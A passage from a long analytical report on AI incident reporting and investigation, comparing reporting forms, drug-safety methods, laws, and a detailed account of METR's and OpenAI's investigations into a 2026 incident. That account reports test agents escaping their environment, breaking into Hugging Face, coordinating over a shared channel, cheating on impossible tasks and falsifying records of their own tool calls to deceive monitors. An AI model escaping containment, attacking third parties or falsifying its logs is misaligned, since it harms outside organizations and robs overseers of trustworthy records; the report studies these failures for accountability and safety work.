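Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) make the fullest argument for requiring little information in a report. Their paper, *FLARE-AI*, describes an open-source system for reporting flaws in AI products, where "flaw" covers both harm that has happened and weaknesses that could lead to it. To design the system, they surveyed 12 existing reporting forms and consulted 49 experts from 32 organizations between June and August 2025.

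The experts disagreed about how much a form should ask for. Security researchers who file reports warned that long forms with many required fields would reduce submissions. Developers and coordinating bodies, who have to act on the reports, wanted more detail. Developers said that to fix a flaw they need to know the model, its version, the access channel (the website, the programming interface or another company's product) and the location, because laws differ from place to place. Several also wanted a better way than a text box to identify the session, such as an automatically generated link. Academic researchers doubted that reporters could fill in some of the fields, because an outsider can seldom know whether training data or a system prompt triggered a flaw.

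Longpre and colleagues chose a form whose length depends on the reporter's answers. It first asks whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone with bad intent could use it, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. A yes to the last question stops the submission and brings up guidance on which authorities to contact, since even possessing the evidence may be a crime. The other two answers determine whether the report is classified as a real-world incident, a security incident, a vulnerability or a hazard. The folder report would be a real-world incident, and the user would not see the questions about an attacker's methods.

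The form requires six items from the reporter: a reporter identifier, the system involved, the type of flaw, a description, the kind of impact and the time. It can grow to 30 fields if she has more information. Optional items include a session identifier, steps to reproduce the behavior, statistics that validate it and evidence files. She can choose "unknown" for the model, an option Longpre and colleagues added because people without it had to pick a wrong model.

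FLARE-AI produces the finished report in JSON, a machine-readable text format that labels every value, or in JSON-LD, which adds links between the values so that a program can tell which company makes the product. The user can just download the file, or send it to any of dozens of developers, agencies and databases. Sending one file to several recipients saves more effort than the short core does. To report one flaw separately through OpenAI's security form, the CERT Coordination Center (a body at Carnegie Mellon University that coordinates fixes for software vulnerabilities), MITRE ATLAS and the AI Incident Database, someone would have to complete 39 required fields, by the survey's counts.

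There is still little evidence that the design works. Longpre and colleagues had security researchers use early prototypes to report flaws they had already found, then fixed the points where the researchers got stuck. Security researchers know what a model version is, but the user with the missing folder may not. Longpre and colleagues leave to future work whether FLARE-AI increases the number of reports or helps recipients sort them faster. They state that people are more likely to submit a report when asked for less, which is plausible and which their reporters also believed, but they give no measurement of it.

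Their own sample report shows how a short form can leave the affected model unclear. The version entry reads "GPT-3.5-Turbo", a name that covered several dated snapshots, while the description concerns weights recovered from two other OpenAI models, ada and babbage. A program could easily route the report to OpenAI, but an outsider trying to repeat the attack would have to work out from the description which model to use.

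Carson Ezell is a lead author of both FLARE-AI and the framework that asks developers to keep complete agent logs, so the two positions are compatible. If they are combined, a short report opens the case and someone with access to the logs completes it. A session identifier links the report to the logs, but only for the developer.

### What the existing forms require

Longpre and colleagues looked at most of the forms in mid-2025 and at two in January 2026. They counted each form's fields and checked which of 29 categories of information it covers. In the table below, AVID is the AI Vulnerability Database, a public catalog of AI failures. MITRE ATLAS is a collection of attacks on AI systems kept by the MITRE Corporation, an American nonprofit. AIAAIC is an independent repository of AI incidents and controversies, and CISA is the US government's cybersecurity agency. The OECD, an intergovernmental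 organization, has published a reporting framework rather than a public form.

| Form | Required fields | All fields | Categories covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI security form (Bugcrowd) | 4 | 7 | 11 |
| Anthropic security form (HackerOne) | 5 | 9–20 | 10 |
| AVID | 6 | 13–19 | 11 |
| AI Incident Database | 7 | 19 | 9 |
| OECD framework | 7 | 29 | 21 |
| AIAAIC | 9 | 10 | 9 |
| MITRE ATLAS | 15 | 53 | 19 |
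| CISA | 18–20 | 28–45 | 17 |
| FLARE-AI | 6 | 17–30 | 22 |

The number of fields on a form is a poor guide to whether it helps anyone judge a cause. Longpre and colleagues report that most of the systems they surveyed collect only the model's name or leave further details to open text boxes. None of the survey's 29 categories is specifically for a system prompt, sampling settings, memory or the number of attempts. The nearest are instructions for replicating the issue, supporting evidence, and information about related systems needed to reproduce it. The longer forms mostly add detail on harm, the people affected, attackers' methods and plans for disclosure. A security team or regulator needs these details, but they would not explain why the agent deleted `old_data`.

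There is a good argument for open text boxes, though. In *AI Incident Collection*, Frase and Dixon compare two reports that American banks file. One is a highly structured form for any transaction above $10,000, and criminals learned to move money in ways that didn't trigger it. The other covers suspicious activity and has free-text fields, categories that officials update as new schemes appear, and room for pages of background. It is messier to analyze but much better at catching new kinds of crime. The comparison favors flexible forms more than short ones, since the suspicious-activity report can be very long. It suggests that a fixed list of causes for AI incidents would miss kinds of failure nobody had thought of yet.

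### What the databases record

The AI Incident Database is the best-known public collection, and its records describe documents about incidents. *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) gives the editors' rules, updated on October 1. Submitters provide the web address, title, author, dates and full text of a source, such as a news article. Editors then attach it to an incident record with a title, a description of about 500 characters, the alleged developer and deployer, the harmed parties and the "implicated systems". That last field takes a named product or model when the source gives one, plus a general class such as AI coding assistants. The database includes further technical detail only if the source contains it.

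Under the guide's but-for test, editors ask whether the harm would probably have occurred in much the same way without the AI system. The answer could be no under all six explanations of the missing folder. Atherton and McGregor define an AI system to include its tools, data, operators and workflows, so a stale memory note and a misleading tool output both count as part of the system. An editor can correctly record that an AI system was implicated without knowing which part went wrong. According to the guide, the database records publicly documented allegations and doesn't independently judge every factual claim in them.

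The same gap affects how editors group incidents. Under the guide, one incident is a variant of another if it involves the same system, similar harms and substantially similar causes. Two folder deletions by the same product would share a system and have similar harms. To judge whether their causes were similar, editors would need versions, prompts and notes that the submission fields don't cover.

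AIAAIC's form, *Report an AI, algorithmic or automation incident or controversy*, requires reporters to answer questions about the impact, the organizations responsible and the issue at stake, and to link to trusted coverage. The field for the technology system's name is not marked as required. Longpre and colleagues counted nine required fields out of ten, so the name appears to be the only optional one.

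The OECD's framework covers more ground. *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025) starts with 88 criteria from four existing schemes, including the AI Incident Database and a portal for product recalls, and reduces them to 29, seven of them mandatory. It keeps any criterion that appears in at least three of the four schemes and adds a few that supply essential details. This method favors information that people already collect. One group of the original criteria is called "data and input", but it describes the data used to train a system, not what the user typed.

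According to *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, the OECD framework includes questions about cause, such as whether the system was a direct cause or a contributing factor, and whether overreliance, misuse or human error played a part. A reporter can therefore name a cause without providing the information needed to check it. Perset and colleagues suggest that policymakers may want additional guidelines for obtaining information about causes from people with privileged access. When they wrote, the OECD's AI Incidents Monitor had no public submissions and drew its cases from news outlets with high web traffic.

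*Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* proposes a template for reports to an outside body, with 30 fields, 17 of them required. The required fields include the model's name and version and the reporter's surname, first name, affiliation and role. The reporter describes what the system did without explaining the cause, and lists suspected contributing factors separately, where "unknown" is allowed. A first report can lack detail, and follow-up and final reports under the same identification number add what people learn later.

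The next table compares four of these schemes on the seven fields. "Free text" means the form has an open field where such details belong.

| Form | Model version | System prompt | Full conversation | Sampling settings | Tool calls and outputs | Memory state | Attempt count |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database | Optional (product or model name) | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent |
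| AIAAIC | Optional (system name) | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent |
| FLARE-AI | Required, "unknown" allowed | Free text | Optional (session identifier or file) | Free text | Free text | Free text | Optional (validation statistics) |
| *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* template | Required | Absent | Absent | Absent | Free text (whether the system connects to tools) | Absent | Absent |

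The template's required fields could be better chosen. A name and affiliation help the recipient follow up, but requiring them discourages the people who know most. *Exploring the AI Incident Documentation Practice* (Turri, 2026), a talk at a US government workshop, proposed a de-identified channel through which engineers and whistleblowers could share detailed failure information without fear of repercussions. Only 3 of the 12 surveyed forms allow anonymous reports. If a form has room for only a few required fields, it could replace the reporter's surname with the date and time of the behavior, which a developer can match against its change log.

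Thin records still support some analysis. The AI Incident Database charts incidents over time, the delay between an incident and its first report, and which publications cover incidents. The MIT Risk Repository's *AI Incident Tracker* classifies all the database's incidents by type of risk and severity of harm, and charts trends in what it calls causal attributes. These record whether a human or an AI was responsible, whether the act was intentional, and whether it happened before or after deployment. The charts help show which kinds of harm make the news, but an incident caused by a stale note would probably fall into the same category as one caused by a bad system prompt.

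### The parallel with drug safety

Drug regulators have for decades used a short form to collect reports of suspected side effects from doctors, patients and companies. Under international guidelines, a report is valid if it has four items: an identifiable patient, an identifiable reporter, a suspected drug and an adverse event. "Identifiable" means only that a real person exists, so initials or an age can be enough for the patient. The reporter doesn't have to show that the drug caused the event.

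Analysts then look for patterns across many reports. Since they don't know how many people took each drug without trouble, they compare shares of reports. If $a$ reports about a drug mention a given reaction and $b$ mention other reactions, while for all other drugs the numbers are $c$ and $d$, the proportional reporting ratio is

$$\text{PRR} = \frac{a/(a+b)}{c/(c+d)}$$

The same calculation works for agents. Suppose a database holds 400 reports about Agent A and 4,600 about other agents. Files deleted against instructions are the subject of 60 of the Agent A reports (15%) and 230 of the others (5%), so the ratio is 3. One common rule in drug safety flags a drug and a side effect for review if there are at least three reports of the two together, the ratio is at least 2 and a statistical test shows that chance is an unlikely explanation. Agent A's file deletions would easily meet this rule,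 and the calculation needs only a product name and a type of harm from each reporter.

Assessors separately judge whether the drug caused a particular patient's reaction, often with the Naranjo scale, a set of ten questions from 1981. A case gets 2 points if the reaction began after the patient took the drug, 1 more if it improved when she stopped, and 2 more if it came back when she took the drug again. The case loses 1 point if there are other possible causes and gains 2 if there are none. Assessors rate the drug a definite cause if the total is 9 or more, a probable cause if it is 5 to 8, a possible cause if it is 1 to 4, and a doubtful cause if it is lower.

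The World Health Organization and the Uppsala Monitoring Centre, which runs its international drug-monitoring program, instead use verbal categories, from "certain" down to "unlikely". Two further categories cover reports that need more data before anyone can assess them, and reports that nobody can assess because the information is insufficient or contradictory and no more is available. The folder report, with its two-message screenshot, would start in the first of these two and probably end in the second. It would still be valid and count towards the pattern.

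Stopping a drug and giving it again are known as dechallenge and rechallenge. If a rash fades when the patient stops the drug and returns when she resumes it, a coincidental infection becomes an unlikely explanation, because it would have had to clear and return at the same times. The equivalent for an agent is a counterfactual replay without the suspected factor, followed by one with it restored. If the suspected factor is the stale memory note, and the record shows only that the note came before the deletion (2 points) and that the folder is gone (1 point), with other causes possible (minus 1), the score is 2, a "possible" cause. If the agent leaves the folder in place without the note (1 point), deletes it again with the note restored (2 points), and the investigator rules out other causes (2 points instead of minus 1), the score rises to 8, or "probable".

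This supports the short form in one respect. Someone who reports a side effect doesn't have to prove it, and regulators who demanded proof at the outset would lose the early warnings the system exists to collect. The follow-up reports in the *Open Problems* template divide the work the same way.

The suspected product is the easiest item to supply in a drug report but among the hardest in an AI report. A patient can read a drug's name and dose off the box, and every tablet in a batch should be the same. An AI product's name does not guarantee that all its users have the same version. Suppose a vendor has moved half of an agent's users to new weights, and deletions make up 25% of complaints about the new version and 5% about the old one. If reports give only the product name and come equally from both groups, deletions will make up 15% of complaints, which is accurate for neither version.

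A second difference favors fuller records. Doctors often can't give a suspect drug again without endangering the patient, and they can never return her body to its earlier state. An investigator with a full record can return an agent to nearly the same state as often as she likes, using copies of the files, at no risk to anyone. A short report therefore loses little in medicine, where even a long one seldom allows a clean experiment, but it can make the experiment impossible for an agent, because provider logs expire and users overwrite their files. The investigator would also need many reruns, whereas Naranjo's scale counts a single improvement as evidence.

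Short-form reporting has also had mixed results in health. CSET, a policy research center at Georgetown University, reviewed incident reporting in several industries and found that voluntary reporting in healthcare had missed incidents and produced data that analysts couldn't compare. It recommends combining mandatory reports, voluntary reports and reports from the public, with an independent agency to investigate the root causes of significant incidents. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025), which draws on nine case studies from safety-critical industries, also treats mandatory thresholds and voluntary channels as parts of one system.

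### What many thin reports can establish

Suppose 500 people file something like the folder report, each with a product name, a date and two sentences.

Any one short report might be a mistake or an invention, but together they make a strong case that the behavior occurred. If each had an even chance of being false, and the errors were independent, the chance that ten were all false would be about 0.1%. But people copy each other's posts, so the errors may not be independent. After Summer Yue's account of her inbox spread, others whose agents had deleted something had a reason to describe it in the same terms. Frase and Dixon note that reports from the public tend to peak for new or high-interest topics and then drop off, so a surge in reports may reflect public attention more than AI behavior.

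The reports can also help show how general a behavior is. If they come from people with different operating systems, folder names and ways of phrasing a prohibition, the behavior doesn't depend on one user's odd setup. It is harder to tell whether the behavior comes from the model, because everyone using the same product may also have the same system prompt and scaffold. Reports from three unrelated products built on one model would be better evidence, provided that each report names the model as well as the product. Most existing forms collect little more than a name.

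Incident reports can rarely establish how often a failure happens. If the 500 reports were genuine and free of duplicates, and the company disclosed that users had run 10 million sessions, then at least 0.005% of sessions ended in such a deletion. The true rate could be a hundred times higher, since nobody knows what share of affected users report. Comparisons between products are more reliable if their users are about equally likely to report, because the unknown share then partly cancels. But a single famous incident can make those reporting rates unequal.

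Thin reports can't establish the cause of a behavior, however many there are. Each of the 500 is compatible with all six explanations, and adding more reports reduces random error but doesn't remove a confounder they share. Ten thousand dated complaints about Claude Code from the week after April 16 would have pointed clearly to that day but left Opus 4.7 and the new prompt line equally suspect.

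## The case for confidential investigation, and what laws and companies provide

Separating the two suspected causes took an experiment inside Anthropic. Customers could learn the answer without seeing the whole prompt, but they needed someone with access to run the comparison and publish an honest result.

Confidential investigation would make that arrangement routine and have outsiders make the comparison. Developers would keep complete records and show them to qualified investigators, who would publish their findings but not the records.

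### What to log and what to publish

Ezell and colleagues separate what belongs in an incident report from what the developer should retain in case an investigator asks. For a tool, the report would include basic details, while the developer would also keep a record of what the agent tried to do with the tool, what the tool returned, how the agent got access, any errors, and the tool's state before, during and after. If a tool misled the agent in the folder report, the retained record would show it, and an investigator could publish that fact without revealing any of the user's file names.

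The best reason for such access is that some tests are possible only inside the company. A company could publish the whole context of a run, but it is unlikely to publish the weights of a model it sells access to. Without the weights, an outsider with a perfect transcript can rerun it only on whatever version the company still offers. Ezell and colleagues suggest that developers let investigators work with the original model and software, on site or through special interfaces, with technical support. They cite the tests that British and American government institutes ran on OpenAI's o1 model before its release as an example of such cooperation.

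Confidentiality may also make people more candid. In *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, Kevin Wei and Lennart Heim compare incident reporting in nine American industries: nuclear power, aviation, pesticides, pharmaceuticals, cybersecurity, dams, rail, workplace safety and healthcare. They distinguish systems for safety learning, which help people prevent future incidents, from systems for accountability, which hold someone responsible for past ones. One system could serve both purposes in theory, but few do, because a company that expects a fine will hesitate to volunteer its mistakes. Wei and Heim suggest building separate systems, perhaps one for sharing information voluntarily, as the Federal Aviation Administration's do, and another that lets the public prompt an audit. The aviation agency runs at least eight voluntary programs, for pilots, flight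 attendants, technicians and others. Likewise, an operator who suspects that a careless line in her system prompt led to the deletion has little reason to post the prompt online, but somewhat more reason to show it to a body that can't penalize her.

An investigator can also combine records that their owners wouldn't show each other. Wei and Heim cite a study that estimated that 91% of collisions between aircraft and wildlife reached the aviation agency's reporting systems. Most reports came through one central system, but at least ten others contributed. Employees of the air traffic organization supplied 7% of the reports and added information to another 7% from other sources. An investigator could similarly combine the scattered records behind the folder report.

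The evidence from other industries is indirect. Aviation and nuclear power have had decades to train investigators and agree on formats, while Wei and Heim describe the investigation of AI incidents as immature. Wei and Heim also exclude security breaches from their analysis, but the most thorough public test of confidential investigation in AI so far came from a security breach.

### Six days inside OpenAI

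In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability escaped their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI (2026) disclosed its part on July 21. Eight days later it announced that two research organizations, METR and Redwood Research, were assessing how the models had behaved. Two METR employees and one Redwood researcher carried out the assessment, and METR published their findings on August 26 as *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

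OpenAI set the period under review, June 26 to July 13. Almost everything the investigators read dated from July 7 or later, which may be why Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) gives the period as July 7 to 13. The two sides agreed on seven questions: which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did and in what order, how they reasoned, whether they concealed their actions, whether they collaborated, and, at OpenAI's request, whether the test itself contributed. METR could describe the scope and terms of its work, but OpenAI could remove any other non-public information from the report. METR took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models for its analysis.

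The investigators visited OpenAI three times, for about two days each. Their findings on each visit depended on which records they had. On the first visit, OpenAI gave them about 80 transcripts and then roughly 200 more, which its staff had found by searching for signs of the intrusion. On the second, the investigators tested how complete this set was. They drew a random sample of 100 messages that the agents had sent one another and looked for the author of each in the transcripts. Fifteen of the messages were about the attack, and the investigators could trace three of those. OpenAI repeated the test with a larger sample and concluded that the set held roughly 30% of the relevant activity.

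OpenAI then ran a simple search for any agent that had used the main message channel and supplied 1,196 transcripts, which partly overlapped with the earlier ones. When the investigators repeated their test, they traced 93 of 100 messages to the exact action that wrote them and linked six more to a likely author. METR estimates that the final set contains a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the channel.

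The fuller set of transcripts changed the findings. It showed that some agents had falsified parts of the record of their own tool calls, and that a recurring label, which the investigators had taken for a phase in a joint project, was the name of an agent that directed many of the others. Someone with only the first 285 transcripts could have studied them carefully and still misunderstood who was coordinating whom.

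#### The seven fields, seen and published

The investigators' best material on the conversation and the tool calls was a set of about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and unedited reasoning. OpenAI attested that it hadn't redacted them, but most lacked a small part of the agent's activity, and some stopped early.

OpenAI told METR which models had been involved. By METR's estimate, about 95% of the agents ran on a research model that OpenAI never intended to release, and about 5% on GPT-5.6 Sol, a public model that OpenAI was testing without its usual filters against hacking. METR also learned what instructions the agents started with and published a summary of them. Each agent was to use only one specified method, and using any other would count as a failure.

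The message channel, which held more than 70,000 messages and files, served as shared notes and was the closest thing to a memory state. METR's report describes token budgets in general terms but gives no temperature or random seed.

OpenAI limited direct quotations from the agents' reasoning to 30, so METR paraphrased the others it used. The investigators' private report to OpenAI contained more than 100 quotations. OpenAI also removed some figures and some context about how it had trained and used the research model. METR states that OpenAI redacted nothing else important to the conclusions, except where the text notes otherwise.

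The number of attempts is only partly public. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, of which about 1,200 used the channel and about 700 joined the attack. The share that joined could be about 3.5%, if OpenAI launched 20,000 agents, or less than 0.8%, if it launched 90,000. Even an exact total would mix agents that had solvable tasks with agents that didn't, and the two groups behaved very differently.

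#### What the investigators could conclude

The agents' tasks came from ExploitGym, a benchmark of hacking exercises. Its creators estimate that 30 to 40% of the exercises can't be solved by the intended method. METR's main conclusion about the cause is that agents given such tasks searched widely for ways to cheat, which led them to the channel, where they found others doing the same. The agents had also read a paper about the benchmark and wrongly believed that an automated scorer would check how they had reached their answers. METR concludes that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how that scorer worked.

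The agents' instructions help rule out the possibility that OpenAI asked for the behavior by telling them to succeed by any means, as the operator does in one explanation of the folder report. The agents' reasoning showed that they knew the attack was outside their task. One concluded, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." But messages on the channel included requests and assignments that agents may have treated as instructions. One researcher told METR that OpenAI had trained its agents to collaborate in certain cases, which might explain why they complied. The agreed scope excluded that question.

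Two obstacles reduced METR's confidence. The first was that the investigators couldn't run the main model. OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it after the incident, and said that its own researchers couldn't use it either. That was a sensible precaution with a model that had just attacked another company, but it ruled out a counterfactual replay, in which investigators would give the model a solvable task in the same environment and see whether it left the channel alone. METR's causal findings therefore rest on reading what the agents wrote and did.

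The second obstacle was the amount of text. Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, so the investigators relied on AI agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models under investigation, to read most of them. Sol overlooked a large amount of data for an early chart, invented differences between two sets of transcripts, and often adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was reviewing. METR never caught it lying but can't rule out that it did. The investigators write that they are less confident in their understanding of this incident than of simpler ones that people can examine by hand.

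The evidence that the break-in happened is very strong, since Hugging Face had detected it on its own side. The role of the impossible tasks is plausible and fits many transcripts, but no experiment confirmed it. The agents' motives are less certain. An AI classifier labeled the motives of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour and found that 97 wanted information about the scorer or access to it, while 89 wanted solutions to their tasks. It judged the scorer to be the main motive for about 60% and solutions for about 30%. METR had no time to check these labels closely and suspects that the two motives were often hard to tell apart.

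### OpenAI's account of the same incident

OpenAI published its own technical report on the same day. By Fortune's count, it has 37 pages and METR's has 91. It covers events from May to late July and addresses how the models learned to behave this way, a question METR had to leave out. METR didn't see OpenAI's report before publication.

OpenAI attributes the incident to impossible tasks, models that would not give up, and messages from other agents that drew the models away from their goals. Its evidence about training comes from a review of the reasoning and actions in millions of past runs. During one of the training runs that contributed to the research model, the agents increasingly probed parts of their environment outside the task. Unauthorized messages between agents stayed about as common, but serious cases, such as sharing data that other agents weren't meant to have, rose sharply.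 Some of this behavior earned a reward, and training strengthens rewarded behavior.

No user or outside researcher could have collected this evidence. But it shows only a trend, since OpenAI didn't report training a similar model without those rewards for comparison. Unlike the transcripts from July, the training records weren't read by anyone independent.

OpenAI's figures on task difficulty support METR's main conclusion. Of the benchmark's 898 tasks, 198 (22%) had not been solved by any model. Yet those tasks made up 93% of the ones that agents discussed on the channel, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely as any other to be discussed. The 22% is lower than the benchmark creators' estimate of 30 to 40%, perhaps because an agent could pass some tasks by a method other than the intended one. OpenAI also found that agents used the channel more when they were allowed more reasoning.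 An unsolvable task probably keeps an agent working longer, so difficulty and duration are hard to separate as causes.

#### An experiment with two changes

OpenAI ran something like a counterfactual replay. After the incident, it built a test of how often a model working on the benchmark attacks infrastructure outside its task. It compared the simple, generic system prompts it uses to evaluate research models with the system prompt and scaffold of a finished product. With the product's setup, such attacks could fall to less than 1% of their rate under the generic prompts.

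This is the most direct experimental evidence on cause in either report, and it suggests that the context and scaffold mattered enormously. Four missing details limit what a reader can conclude from it:

- The model: OpenAI doesn't name the one it tested, and it had locked away the research model that drove the attack.
- The factor: the prompt and the scaffold changed together, so either could account for the drop.
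- The setup: one passage of the report describes the product as ChatGPT and another as Codex, OpenAI's coding agent.
- The counts: OpenAI gives neither the number of runs nor the rate before the change, and "can drop" may describe the best result.

OpenAI calls the experiments preliminary in one of the two passages. It could have fixed most of this by publishing the two system prompts, the model's name and four numbers, without releasing a transcript.

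#### Where the two reports disagree

The reports give different motives, which call for different remedies. OpenAI describes agents that tried to cheat by finding the solutions to their tasks, while METR concludes that they mostly wanted to understand the scorer. If the agents wanted answers, a company should guard its answer keys more closely. If they wanted to get past an imagined check, removing impossible tasks and telling agents how the scoring works would help more.

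OpenAI and METR also seem to disagree about the logs. OpenAI writes that none of the attempts it observed to manipulate tool records affected the logs that its graders or monitors see. METR found at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of its set, that contained falsified tool calls, all of them in small and obvious tests. Both could be right if a log accurately recorded the text the model received, but an agent had arranged for that text to give a false account of what happened on the machine. A reader who has neither the logs nor the transcripts can't tell whether this explains the difference.

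### What the laws require

None of the main reporting rules mentions a system prompt, transcript or sampling setting. Wei and Heim found that, as of July 2025, only China and the European Union had adopted incident reporting mandates for general-purpose AI. China's 2023 rules require companies to report illegal content to the government and to give users a way to report problems. Neither duty has much to do with the cause of an agent's behavior.

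Article 73 of the EU's AI Act covers high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants or control critical infrastructure. The provider must report a serious incident, which includes a death, serious harm to property or a breach of fundamental rights, within 15 days, or sooner in the gravest cases. It must then investigate, and it must inform the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. That rule would protect the evidence, because the incident can't be replayed under the same conditions once the company has patched the system. But the article doesn't list what the report must contain.

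The Act also requires high-risk systems to record events automatically, and companies to keep the logs for at least six months. For most systems, it describes the purpose of the logs but does not specify their contents. Logs from certain systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other physical traits must include the input data behind each match. None of the high-risk duties apply yet. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that amendments had postponed them to December 2, 2027 for some systems and August 2, 2028 for others.

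Article 55 separately requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office. A voluntary Code of Practice explains how they can comply. Under its third draft, companies would report the chain of events, as far as they could reconstruct it, and a root-cause analysis. Ezell and colleagues objected that the EU hadn't described how to conduct such an analysis or what information it should use.

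Commitment 9 of the final Code partly addresses this. It requires signatories to name the model involved, describe the chain of events and provide a root-cause analysis. The analysis must cover the outputs that led to the incident and the factors behind them, including "the inputs used" and any failure of safeguards. The first report is due within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm, and the final one within 60 days after the company resolves the incident. A conscientious company could read "inputs" to include the system prompt, memory notes and tool outputs, but another could supply only the user's last message.

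California's SB 53, in force since January 1, 2026, gives developers of the largest models 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services, or 24 hours if someone's life is in imminent danger. The report must include the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short, plain description, and whether the incident involved the company's internal use of a model. The law exempts these reports from public records requests but does not require the detailed record that would justify keeping them confidential.

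New York's RAISE Act sets a shorter deadline of 72 hours and likewise requires a brief description. Mondaq reported in April 2026 that the act takes effect on January 1, 2027, though developers must register from November, according to WXXI News. A company with an incident in December 2026 would therefore have to comply with California's law and, if it offers its models in Europe, with the EU's duty for general-purpose models.

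These laws also cover few incidents. Nearly all of California's categories involve death, injury or a catastrophe. The exception covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke such deception, in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. The Hugging Face break-in might qualify, but the deletion of `old_data` clearly would not.

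The table compares the rules with what METR saw and what the two reports on the break-in disclosed. "Inputs" means the field could fall under the Code's phrase "the inputs used".

| Source | Model version | System prompt | Full conversation | Sampling settings | Tool calls and outputs | Memory state | Attempt count |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Not named | Not named | Not named | Not named | Not named | Not named | Not named |
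| EU Code, Commitment 9 | Model involved | Inputs | Inputs | Not named | Inputs, and the outputs that led to the incident | Inputs | Not named |
| California SB 53 | Not named | Not named | Not named | Not named | Not named | Not named | Not named |
| New York RAISE Act | Not named | Not named | Not named | Not named | Not named | Not named | Not named |
| What METR saw | Both models identified | Task instructions | About 1,300 transcripts, with gaps | Not stated | In the transcripts, some falsified | Messages between agents | Approximate |
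| What METR published | One public name, one internal label | Summary of instructions | Short quotations and paraphrases | Token budgets only, partly redacted | Summaries and examples | Examples and totals | "Tens of thousands" launched, about 700 in the attack |
| What OpenAI published | One public name, one description | General description | Summary | Reasoning effort only | Summary | Summary of messages between agents | Number of tasks |

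The laws require less disclosure to regulators than METR needed to answer even its seven questions, but they don't prevent a regulator from asking for more. Under Article 92 of the AI Act, the European Commission can appoint independent experts to evaluate a general-purpose model and can request access to the model, including its source code.

### When the investigated company sets the scope

Readers of a confidential investigation can't check the records, so they have to trust the people who did. Trusting them is harder when the company under investigation has chosen the dates, agreed to the questions, assembled the first records and held the right to redact. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR thinks a full inquiry should examine, among other things, whether particular training runs reinforced the behavior and whether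 the developer's planned remedies would work. OpenAI's terms left out both. They also left out how well OpenAI had responded, although Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company had missed several signs that its models were escaping their test environments.

The investigators at METR weren't entirely free of pressure either, because METR depends on good relations with AI companies. It acknowledges that when making judgment calls during drafting, it considered the risk that a harsh report would discourage companies from inviting outsiders again, though it stands by its conclusions. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* wanted companies to grant "NTSB-level access and editorial independence", referring to the National Transportation Safety Board, the American agency that investigates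 plane crashes. If companies refuse, the commenter suggested, legislators should consider compelling them to grant such access after severe incidents.

There are good replies to part of this. METR published the terms, so readers know that it didn't discuss training because training was outside the scope, not because it found nothing there. When the investigators showed that their records were incomplete, OpenAI supplied more than four times as many transcripts as before. The tracing test worked because METR drew its own random sample, and other investigators could use the same test on any company's logs.

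OpenAI also disclosed some embarrassing facts that METR wasn't allowed to examine. According to OpenAI's report, a monitoring tool raised an alert on June 27, and on-call staff traced the activity to the evaluation and advised that there was no need to stop it. A company that wanted only to protect itself might have left that out, but readers can't know what else OpenAI could have included.

The objection is strongest for claims about training. METR's readers can rely on outsiders for what the agents did and, to a lesser degree, for why the tasks provoked it. But they have only OpenAI's word that rewards in training taught the models to behave this way, and a company has an interest in which cause people accept. OpenAI's explanation, "a rare and unexpected confluence of events", is more comfortable for the company than a habit that its training methods regularly produce. The evidence may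 well support OpenAI's account, but an investigator would need the training records to confirm that.

Compulsory access would fix the problem of scope, but it would somewhat reduce candor if the body that could compel access could also impose fines. The NTSB avoids part of this conflict because it determines causes and leaves penalties to others. An equivalent body for AI could receive voluntary reports of minor incidents and have a right to the full record of any incident above a set level of severity. This would fit Wei and Heim's advice to keep learning and accountability in separate systems.

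Even a well-designed agency could investigate only a few incidents. According to The Decoder, METR expects a full inquiry to take weeks or months, and suggests narrower first investigations to establish basic facts sooner. The investigation at OpenAI took three people six days on site, not counting the writing. At that rate, the nearly 700 incidents that the Centre for Long-Term Resilience found in six months would take one person about 55 years. Most would take far less effort than a break-in involving hundreds of agents, but an incident like the loss of `old_data` would still be unlikely to be investigated.

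## The case for treating a report as a lead to be tested

METR's investigators read far more about the agents that attacked Hugging Face than outsiders will read about an incident like a deleted folder. They still couldn't confirm why the attack happened, because nobody could run the main model again. Some researchers think the same limit applies to every report, because even a complete report records only what an agent did with the inputs it had, while a claim about cause also concerns what the agent would have done with different inputs. They therefore treat a report as a lead to be tested by experiment.

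### One record, one outcome

Suppose the user in the folder report publishes all seven fields. Her record contains the stale note calling `old_data` a duplicate, and the agent cites the note in its plan as the reason for removing the folder. But the record also contains her earlier request to remove everything the tests don't need, and the agent might have deleted the folder because of that request alone. Her record covers one run with the note in the context and none without it. Testing whether the note caused the deletion would take more runs, both with and without the note, and extra detail about the one run can't replace them.

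The agent's stated reason doesn't establish the cause either. In *Why Did My Model Do That?*, Singh, Kroiz and colleagues asked an open model, Kimi K2.5, to improve a company's email pitch to investors. One of the company's files revealed that its main client used the product to surveil an ethnic minority in Myanmar. The model added its concerns to the email in 65% of runs, and it endorsed many motives at once when justifying this. Removing the ethical content from the file lowered the rate to 35%, about three times the effect of any other single change, although ethics wasn't the motive the model cited most often.

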